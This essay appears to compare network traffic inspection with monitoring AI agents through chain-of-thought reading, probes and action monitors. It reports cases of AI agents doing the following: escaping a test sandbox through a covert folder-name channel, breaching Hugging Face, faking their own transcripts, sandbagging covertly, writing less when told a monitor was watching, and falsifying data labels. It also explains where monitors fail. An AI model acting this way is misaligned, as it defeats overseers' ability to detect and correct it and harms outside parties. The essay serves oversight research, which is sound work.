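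Others want developers to disclose more. draganover asks every frontier developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' time horizons without chain of thought change with perplexity. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

OpenAI has suggested going further than disclosure. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped developers could agree on common limits. Altman linked the idea to the White House Accords, in which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards. Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores but notes that they reflect only pretraining and are hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently.

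A limit on perplexity could slow the growth of reasoning without a chain of thought, which a promise to keep graders away from the chain of thought can't do. It would also apply to every competitor that agreed to it, so none of them could gain business by ignoring it. But it would limit how good the models could become, so companies would give up much more by accepting it than by making the promise about graders.

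## Who controls the endpoint

Premise 4 of the argument from encryption is that inspectors have no other vantage point as good as the one encryption takes away. This was never true for some network inspectors. TLS protects a connection only between its endpoints, so anyone who controls one of those two machines can still read everything sent over it. A company can do this fairly easily because it owns its employees' computers, but an internet provider, which doesn't own its customers' computers, can't.

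### Decrypting traffic at a company proxy

A company that wants to read its employees' encrypted traffic first installs its own root certificate on every work computer. The browser will then accept any certificate that the company signs. When an employee looks up cardiology appointments on the clinic's website, the company can read the request in five steps:

1. The browser sends its ClientHello towards the clinic. A proxy on the company's network intercepts the message.
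2. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the clinic and checks the clinic's real certificate.
3. The proxy creates a second certificate in the clinic's name, signs it with the company's key and sends it to the browser.
4. The browser accepts this certificate and agrees on a key with the proxy, which it takes to be the clinic.
5. The browser sends its request. The proxy decrypts it, reads the word "cardiology", encrypts the request again with the key it shares with the clinic, and forwards it.

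Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this, because the proxy takes part in both handshakes and doesn't have to record traffic and decrypt it later. But the method fails on a visitor's phone that uses the same Wi-Fi. The phone doesn't have the company's root certificate, so its browser shows a warning instead of the page.

Durumeric and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how common this was. Their method resembles the one that exposed imitations of Skype. Each browser has a characteristic ClientHello, and the encrypted request that follows also names the browser. If the request names Firefox but the ClientHello isn't one that Firefox would send, some other program must have made the connection. The researchers, who included Vern Paxson, the author of Bro, applied this test to nearly eight billion handshakes that reached three kinds of server:

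| Where the researchers looked | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Sites hosted by Cloudflare, US visitors only | 10.9% | 54% |

These rates were more than ten times earlier estimates. Security suffered because the browser could check only its connection to the proxy, and had to rely on the proxy to protect the connection to the website. Many proxies used outdated encryption on that second connection, and some didn't check the website's certificate properly. Some of the interception came from antivirus programs on people's own computers, which had similar faults.

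A carelessly designed interceptor can also expose people who never agreed to inspection. In 2014 and 2015 Lenovo sold laptops with an advertising program called Superfish, which intercepted TLS and used the same signing key on every machine. Anyone who extracted that key from one laptop could impersonate any website to all the others.

Software on the device can monitor text without intercepting traffic. A security program or a parental filter can read a page after the browser has decrypted it, or search a file for card numbers before the computer sends it. Changes to TLS don't affect such a program, but somebody has to install it on each device and keep the user from removing it.

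### When the inspector doesn't own the device

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan began telling customers in the capital to install a government-issued root certificate. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the providers were intercepting connections to at least 37 domains, including those of Google, Facebook and Twitter. The government ended the interception in early August and described it as a test. Two weeks later, Apple, Google and Mozilla changed their browsers to reject the certificate, even on computers whose owners had installed it. Kazakhstan tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the browser makers blocked that one too.

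Kazakhstan's government controlled the network and could pressure its citizens, but it didn't control the browsers. A company with a few hundred work computers is in a stronger position, because browser makers accept that an employer may inspect its own machines.

A similar dispute concerns messages on phones. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and receiver's devices can decrypt a message. To search those messages, the service would have to scan them on the phone before encrypting them. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to detect images of child abuse. Supporters argued that the services would otherwise have no way to find such images. Opponents replied that the scanner would run on hundreds of millions of innocent people's phones,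 so even rare errors would produce many false accusations. They also argued that a government could later add other material to the search. EU governments disagreed for more than three years, then in November 2025 adopted a negotiating position without compulsory scanning.

Apple had already given up a narrower plan. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, and that staff would review an account after about 30 matches. Security researchers raised much the same objections, and Apple paused the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022.

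All of these disputes were about who had the right to carry out endpoint inspection on somebody else's device, not about whether it works.

### What a developer can do with its own model

An AI developer doesn't have this problem with a model it runs on its own servers. It can install a monitor without anyone's permission, and it can also do several things that no network inspector could.

Whoever controls the endpoint can run the model again from the same point and compare the results. They can also change one detail of the input, such as the shopper's remark about being fairly sure that £20 was enough. If the model answers yes with the remark and no without it, the remark probably decided the answer, whatever the chain of thought contains. A DPI device, by contrast, gets one copy of each connection.

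The developer can also change the model's activations while it works. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company had written 100 scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of those directions, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, while steering in random directions had no such effect. The first result had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and only someone with access to its weights could have discovered this by steering.

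These methods have limits in practice. Rerunning a long task costs about as much as running it the first time, and if the agent has already deleted a customer's backups, the developer can't rerun it on the same data. The methods also require that somebody can still run the model.

### Why weights are not like a key

Someone with the right TLS key can recover the exact page that the server sent. A developer with a model's weights can compute all its activations, but these are thousands of numbers for each token in each layer, and no fixed dictionary translates them into words. One could therefore object that the developer controls the endpoint but still can't read the activations.

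The most common way to extract information from activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on examples with known answers. They might collect activations from a thousand attempts where the model cheated at a task and a thousand where it didn't, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe outputs a score only for whether the model cheated. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it fast enough to use while a model works. Goodfire sells monitoring products of this kind, so it has an interest in the result.

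A probe detects only what its developers thought to train it for. Probes for cheating and lying might reveal nothing about a model that was quietly collecting passwords. Henry, who builds probes, writes that his own detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. The concept of theft is active in an agent that refuses to steal a password, just as it is in one that is about to steal it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that comes closer to decryption. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain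 the information the second copy needs.

The method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what the model might be thinking. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't write this down. The researchers confirmed these findings with other techniques. In a separate test, automated auditors were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had these descriptions.

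But the training directly rewards only a good reconstruction, not a true or even a readable description. The descriptions came out as ordinary English and became more informative as training went on, though in principle the two copies could settle on a private code, using "marn" for some pattern in the activations that has no English name. Someone reading a description in English still can't tell which parts are accurate, whereas a TLS message that decrypts correctly is certain to be the one that was sent.

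### Monitoring written and latent reasoning

In August 2026, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov directly tested how much a monitor loses when a model stops writing out its reasoning (*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*). They compared a version of the model that wrote down its steps with two that used activations instead of words (latent reasoning) and one that answered immediately.

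The monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. The researchers added a correct hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They also ran each question without the hint, and counted the model as relying on it if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was included. The monitors received only the run with the hint.

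The score in the table is the chance that a monitor gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case of reliance than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. One monitor, a language model fine-tuned for the job, read all the text each version produced, which for three of the four was only the answer. The other, a probe, read the activations at the answer. The test questions came from datasets that neither monitor had trained on.

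| Version of the model | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Social questions, text monitor | Social questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent reasoning, first method | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Latent reasoning, second method | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The choice of task made more difference than whether the model wrote its reasoning down. In maths, when a model relied on the hint, its answer differed from the last number it had calculated in 79% of cases, compared with 4% of other cases, so a text monitor could look for the contradiction. In a set of common-sense questions, the equivalent figures were 26% and 7%, because a model can make up plausible support for almost any answer. Swapping in reasoning from an unrelated question to force a mismatch raised the text monitor's average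 score on that set from 0.68 to 0.82.

This partly answers the objection about weights. In most cases the probe did at least as well as the text monitor, so a developer with access to activations could often detect reliance on a hint even after the readable reasoning had gone. But one probe fell to 0.53, close to chance, when it moved from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones, and an ideal monitor for an AI agent would have to handle tasks nobody had anticipated.

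The experiment also gave written reasoning less opportunity to reveal reliance on hints than it has in practice. The maths models had learned to write only equations, such as "3*400=1200", so their chains of thought could not include "the user seems to want 1020", which a frontier model might well write. All the models had about one billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints so that there would be something to detect. Nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model working as an agent.

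Probes might also stop working if a developer trained a model against them. Ferreira and colleagues note that attackers have already fooled monitors of this kind. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. An agent doing a customer's work normally has neither, but its developer has both and could make the probe ineffective by accident, as Baker and colleagues did with chain-of-thought monitoring.

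### Customers receive the ciphertext

A company that builds a product on someone else's model is in a position much closer to the middlebox's. Its software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API. Green found that the company receives the raw chain of thought only as ciphertext, which its software sends back with the next request.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of instructions for these customers, a customer can ask for a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, but the newest Claude models return an empty field by default. The customer pays for every token of the reasoning, including those it never sees. Several models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

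OpenAI's documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain must store the encrypted reasoning themselves. After an incident, such a customer might hold the only copy of the reasoning, and only OpenAI would be able to decrypt it.

In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking through the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his own computer. He expected to find the agent's reasoning but found only about 600 characters of ciphertext.

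Anthropic writes that summaries prevent misuse but does not say what kind. One obvious candidate is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. A full chain of thought is particularly useful for this because it shows how a model solves a problem as well as what it concludes. Leaving the summary out also lets an answer start sooner. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, the server also uses the encrypted reasoning that a customer returns to verify that Claude wrote it.

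When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it gave another reason for hiding the model's reasoning from users. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought, so it didn't want to train the model to keep its reasoning polite or compliant, but it also didn't want to show users the raw reasoning. If customers could read everything, the developer would be under pressure to train the model to make its reasoning presentable, which can teach a model to hide things. Encrypting the reasoning sent to customers may therefore help keep it reliable for the developer, the only party that can read it.

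The encryption hasn't always kept models' reasoning hidden. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, disclosed a flaw that had let outsiders recover hidden reasoning from several providers' models. The providers have since largely fixed it.

Customers who want to monitor their own agents lose a good deal, though they still have the final answers and the tool calls, which usually run on their own systems. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. A summary of the chain of thought should help, but it is most likely to leave out short remarks that seem unimportant, such as the photo-renaming agent's idea of guessing the missing dates.

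A customer has two ways around this. It can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, which puts it in the same position as a developer. Or, as Henry suggests, it can run a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and read that model's activations instead. Henry calls the second model a proxy because it may not react to the inputs as the first one does.

### What outside evaluators and regulators can see

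Outside evaluators see only as much as a developer lets them. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of them far more access than an API customer gets. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), Rein and Kaufman describe three weeks in which they could study the company's internal code, documentation, and monitor prompts and settings, and interview about a dozen of its staff. Rein works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Kaufman for Redwood Research.

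Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was shorter, with a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and from messages the agents had sent one another.

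The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could therefore repeat the agents' decisions with a changed input, or compute activations that OpenAI hadn't saved. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either the investigators' report or OpenAI's own. For this model, the advantages of having access to the endpoint had largely disappeared within weeks, and the investigators depended on the text.

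Regulators usually see less than that. The reports to the EU's AI Office that Constantin described, for example, include only a few samples. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. If the Commission asked only for ordinary API access, it would presumably get the same summaries and ciphertext as any customer.

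Premise 4 therefore fails for developers but largely holds for everyone else, unless a developer or a law gives them access. Similarly, when encryption stopped internet providers from reading network payloads, employers could still read them under the same protocol.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI could see more of what its agents were doing than any middlebox could see of a connection, but for more than a week it did not notice that the agents had broken out of their test environment. OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong.

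The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox without direct internet access. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents kept trying and looked for the solutions elsewhere. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

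The sandbox included Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. Agents had been leaving one another notes there since May, during earlier training. The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In July they began putting messages in folder names, which made Artifactory a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. On 8 July they used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which they thought might hold answers to the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

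Nearly all of this was readable. When OpenAI reviewed the agents' chains of thought after the incident, it found them highly explicit about attempts to deceive the program that graded them. The company also searched millions of old transcripts and could measure how cheating had increased during training. All that evidence had existed in legible text for weeks or months.

Nobody had read it because the monitor wasn't running. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and gave less attention to research work such as this test. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

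That estimate comes from the company whose monitoring was missing, and it relies on a system the company revised after it knew what to look for. Paging somebody also doesn't guarantee that they will act. On 27 June an ordinary security tool raised an alarm about the same test. Staff investigated, found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, and advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. Responders shut it down and found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the significance of the messages.

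The text wasn't entirely trustworthy either. Henry reports that METR found the agents had researched how to fake or delete parts of their own transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. METR also found successful fakes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may concern different logs, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better fakes.

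An incident like this can go unnoticed even when an agent's reasoning is written down and readable. To stop one, a monitor has to cover the work and recognise the problem, and staff have to act on the alert. Suppose a developer monitors 60% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 90% of the serious misbehaviour it reads, and staff act on 80% of those alerts. If the three rates are independent, the developer stops 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%, of incidents. Flagging all the misbehaviour the monitor reads would raise this to 48%, while monitoring all the work would raise it to 72%. These figures are invented, but in July actual coverage of the work that mattered was close to zero.

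OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It checks the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and by auditing its current internal traffic.

OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, it expects them to pause the work. In June, staff had confirmed that the alert was real but let the test continue.

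## What can be learned without readable text

On a network, an inspector who can't read the content and controls neither endpoint can still see metadata. In the same position, an inspector monitoring an AI agent can see mostly the agent's actions, because a tool call has to be explicit enough for a program to carry it out. The rest of premise 4 depends on how much an inspector can learn from this evidence compared with readable text.

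### Traffic analysis

Traffic analysis means inferring what a connection carries from the size, timing and direction of its packets. HTTPS hides the text of a web page but not its size. Suppose the clinic's website has a page for each department, and the cardiology page is 840 kB, the dermatology page 310 kB and the eye clinic's page 455 kB. To infer which page an employee had opened, someone at the office could load every page in advance, note the sizes and compare them with the amount of data the employee received.

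Website fingerprinting uses the same idea to identify a whole site when the observer can't see its address. Researchers usually test it on Tor, which hides more than most systems. Tor sends traffic through three relays, so an observer near the user sees only the address of the first. It also packs data into fixed-size cells. The observer can still see how many cells go in each direction, in what order and when.

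Sirinam, Imani and colleagues (2018) recorded 1,000 visits to each of 95 popular sites over Tor for *Deep Fingerprinting*. They trained a neural network on only the sequence of cell directions, with +1 for outgoing and −1 for incoming. It identified the correct site about 98% of the time. Accuracy was still just over 90% when a defence filled gaps in the traffic with dummy cells.

In that test, every visit was to one of the 95 sites. In a harder test that included visits to other sites, the network identified 94% of the visits to monitored sites and was right about 99% of the visits it flagged. But the recordings came from an automated browser, which loads pages far more uniformly than people do. People also open pages deep inside a site and keep several tabs open, and sites change over time.

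Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, instead used real people's traffic, collected at a Tor exit relay. This is the last of the three relays and can see where each connection is going, which gave them the correct answers for training. Accuracy was above 95% when they monitored five popular sites but fell below 80% with 25. They concluded that an attacker probably couldn't monitor more than a small set of sites in practice.

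### Whisper Leak

Chatbots leak information in a similar way because most of them send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. TLS encrypts each piece but barely changes its length, so an observer can see roughly how long successive words are and how quickly they arrive.

In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* that packet sizes and timing alone can be enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They trained classifiers on only this data to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from a much larger set of unrelated questions. Across 28 language models from major providers, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct.

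McDonald and Bar Or also considered an observer for whom only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. By flagging only the highest-scoring conversations, the classifiers could find 5% to 20% of the targets on many of the models without any false alarms. That may be enough for a government that wants a few names, though it would disappoint an observer who wants to catch every such conversation.

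Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a reply. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding replies, sending words in batches and injecting extra packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind recovers only the topic, so it can't distinguish a money launderer from a law student asking about money laundering. It also works only for topics that someone chose in advance and collected examples of.

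### Testing monitors with and without the reasoning

An agent's actions are much better evidence than packet sizes, since a monitor can read each tool call in full. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study published in December 2025, compared three groups of monitors on the same work to find out how much a monitor loses without the chain of thought. One group read only the chain of thought. Another read only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, which the researchers treated as a guide to what would remain if models stopped writing out their reasoning. The third group read everything.

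The study used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. To score a monitor, the researchers needed to know independently what the model had done, and they arranged this in three ways:

- In an intervention test, they changed something in the prompt, measured whether the model's behaviour shifted and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced it. In one test, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. One chain of thought included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."
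- In a process test, they used problems with few routes to the right answer, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. When the model answered correctly, the monitor had to find evidence of one of those routes.
- In an outcome-property test, the result itself settled the question. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

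The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating attempts and clears 95 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. One that flags half of all attempts at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

The researchers chose this score because models misbehave at different rates, which distorts more common measures of accuracy such as the F1 score. Suppose a monitor is right about 99% of bad attempts and 99% of good ones. Its F1 score is 0.99 if half the attempts are bad, but only about 0.66 if one in 100 is. A model that behaved better would appear harder to monitor. The product of the two rates is 0.98 in both cases.

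Monitors that saw only actions did moderately well at best. Those that saw only the chain of thought did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. More thinking time also helped monitors more when they could read the chain of thought. According to the paper, a monitor limited to actions or very short reasoning may not reliably detect properties that matter for safety.

### GPT-6 Astra and the three kinds of monitor

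In September 2026, OpenAI ran an updated set of these tests on GPT-6 Astra. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors limited to actions, but their advantage had shrunk. Astra's actions were more informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its chain of thought was less informative at most lengths, largely because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The combined monitor generally did worse on Astra, so the better evidence from actions didn't make up for the less informative reasoning.

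Some of the improvement in action monitoring was real. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or opinion that had influenced them. In a third, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, and monitors caught Astra more often because it hid them less skilfully. A future model that hid figures better would lose that part of Astra's advantage. Two other gains came mostly from monitors' mistakes about Sol.

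OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave and, in most cases, to avoid detection. The results depended heavily on the kind of misbehaviour:

| Astra's instructions | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor reading reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a simulated OpenAI service during a coding task | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost nothing when built for this test |
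| Escape a sandbox and disable a test monitor | Missed some escapes, especially when Astra used little reasoning | Missed none |
| Attack a decoy server | Caught every successful attack, until OpenAI told Astra about the monitor | Caught every successful attack |
| Deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught fewer than 11% when Astra tried to hide it | Caught almost none |

In the decoy test, Astra wrote less when OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, even without an instruction to hide anything. Some of its successful attacks contained no written reasoning. The length of a chain of thought is a kind of metadata, and an unexpectedly empty one could be a reason to look more closely at the model's actions. It would be weak evidence, though, because Astra also writes little on easy, honest tasks.

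The near-perfect result in the sabotage test came from a monitor that OpenAI set up to miss as little as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system has to be more selective, because its highest-priority alerts page the security team. Astra sometimes avoided triggering alerts at that level.

### Watching only the actions

The UK institute's December 2026 results are less encouraging for monitoring actions alone. According to 凤凰网, Taylor and colleagues had models try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their operations without reading their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

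The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Including those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. In another pre-release test, it considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, so it may have behaved differently there than it would in ordinary use.

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. One likely reason is that a longer attack gives a monitor more chances to catch it. If each attack took five actions and a monitor had an independent 50% chance of flagging each action, the monitor would detect about 97% of attacks. In practice, a disguise that works for the first action will often work for the next, so the benefit is smaller.

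These detection rates also depend on which attacks the testers chose. Before a model's release there are usually no real attacks to test a monitor on, so developers have models generate artificial ones. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. Website fingerprinting had a similar problem when it moved from an automated browser to real users.

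### Ten million actions a day

A monitor with an excellent score can still produce more alarms than people can check. Suppose a developer's agents take ten million actions a day, of which one in a million is harmful. A monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones, so its score is 0.95 × 0.999, or 0.949.

| | Actions per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
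| Harmful | 10 | About 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | About 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm took a person five minutes to check, the developer would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The score does not reflect this problem because its designers deliberately made it independent of how common the misbehaviour is.

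A developer can reduce the workload with a second, more careful monitor that reviews only what the first one flags. If the second monitor kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, staff would receive about 100 false alarms and eight or nine real ones a day. The two monitors together would score about 0.855, lower than the first monitor alone, but they would produce few enough alarms for staff to handle.

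Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how rare serious incidents can be. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity, or one in about 120 million transcripts. This search was easier than live monitoring because Anthropic knew what kind of incident it was looking for and could take its time.

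Each additional filter can also discard a real alarm. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person after the later filters. In the example above, the published figure would be 95% and the unpublished one about 86%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, but GovAI notes that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

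### What actions show late

Harmful actions may not look suspicious until the damage is done. For the server agent, deleting one old backup is ordinary maintenance. By the time the agent has deleted enough backups to make its purpose clear, the data may be gone. A developer can have the monitor approve each tool call before the program carries it out, but the monitor must then judge the early calls with the least evidence of the agent's purpose.

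Even when a monitoring system flags an agent quickly, the agent may have time to do harm before it is stopped. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an incident at OpenAI in which an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

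Without an alarm, the delay can be much longer. One of the four incidents Anthropic found dated from January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August, even though the evidence was in its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set that should have been included. Anthropic found that set while preparing material for METR.

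### What actions may never show

Sandbagging is the hardest case for monitoring based on actions, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Anyone who saw only the second figure would probably have concluded Astra was a somewhat weaker model. OpenAI could tell the drop was deliberate because it had given the instruction and had the first figure for comparison.

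Reading the chain of thought used to fill this gap. A monitor looking for sandbagging caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, even when OpenAI had told Sol to hide the sandbagging. With Astra, the same approach caught fewer than 11% of deliberate errors on these questions and none on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly.

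Even researchers who can compare two versions of a test sometimes mistake errors for sandbagging. In OpenAI's original study, sandbagging seemed to become harder to detect late in one model's training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was getting some questions wrong by chance. The analysis had counted those errors as sandbagging that the monitor missed. The researchers now use some of the model's answers to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the rest to score the monitor.

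Testers can look for inconsistencies, such as failing easy questions while answering harder ones on the same subject. They can also compare a model with its predecessor. These checks should expose careless sandbagging, but not a model that does slightly worse across a whole subject.

Intent is similarly difficult to infer from a single action, though repeated runs can help. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. If the false labels had been random slips, those runs should have produced about 34. The comparison suggests that Astra's labelling depended on more than its ability to read the data, but nobody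 could have learned that from one false label in an ordinary project.

A monitor can block a dangerous action without identifying the intent behind it. The developer still needs to know the intent afterwards, because clearer instructions might prevent an honest mistake, whereas a model that falsifies data on purpose may need retraining.

### Systems that somebody controls

In one respect, agents are easier to monitor than network traffic. If two gigabytes leave the clinic's network at three in the morning, a middlebox can't tell whether the data is a routine backup or stolen patient records, and the clinic can't see what happens to the data on the machine that receives it.

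To destroy data, steal money or break into a company, an agent has to reach a system that somebody controls. The system's owner can log or block what the agent does there. For example, a backup service can record every deletion and require a second person to approve it, whether or not anyone could read what the agent wrote beforehand.

This has already exposed at least one agent. During a security test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test's infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert in the systems of AISI, which was running the test, but did no damage and leaked no information.

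The system's owner isn't always the agent's developer, however. All four incidents Anthropic found involved other organisations' systems, and those organisations may have had weaker logging or none. Agents may also learn to tamper with the logs. Rein writes that current models still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. He still recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protecting the software that records and displays it as critical security infrastructure. A log is much better evidence if it's kept on a machine the agent can't write to.

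Some harms don't involve breaking into or damaging any system. An agent can give a customer bad advice or leave a problem out of a safety report, and the harm comes when a person acts on the advice or the report. Sandbagging is similar because it produces only a low test score, which a developer might take as evidence that the model is safe to release.
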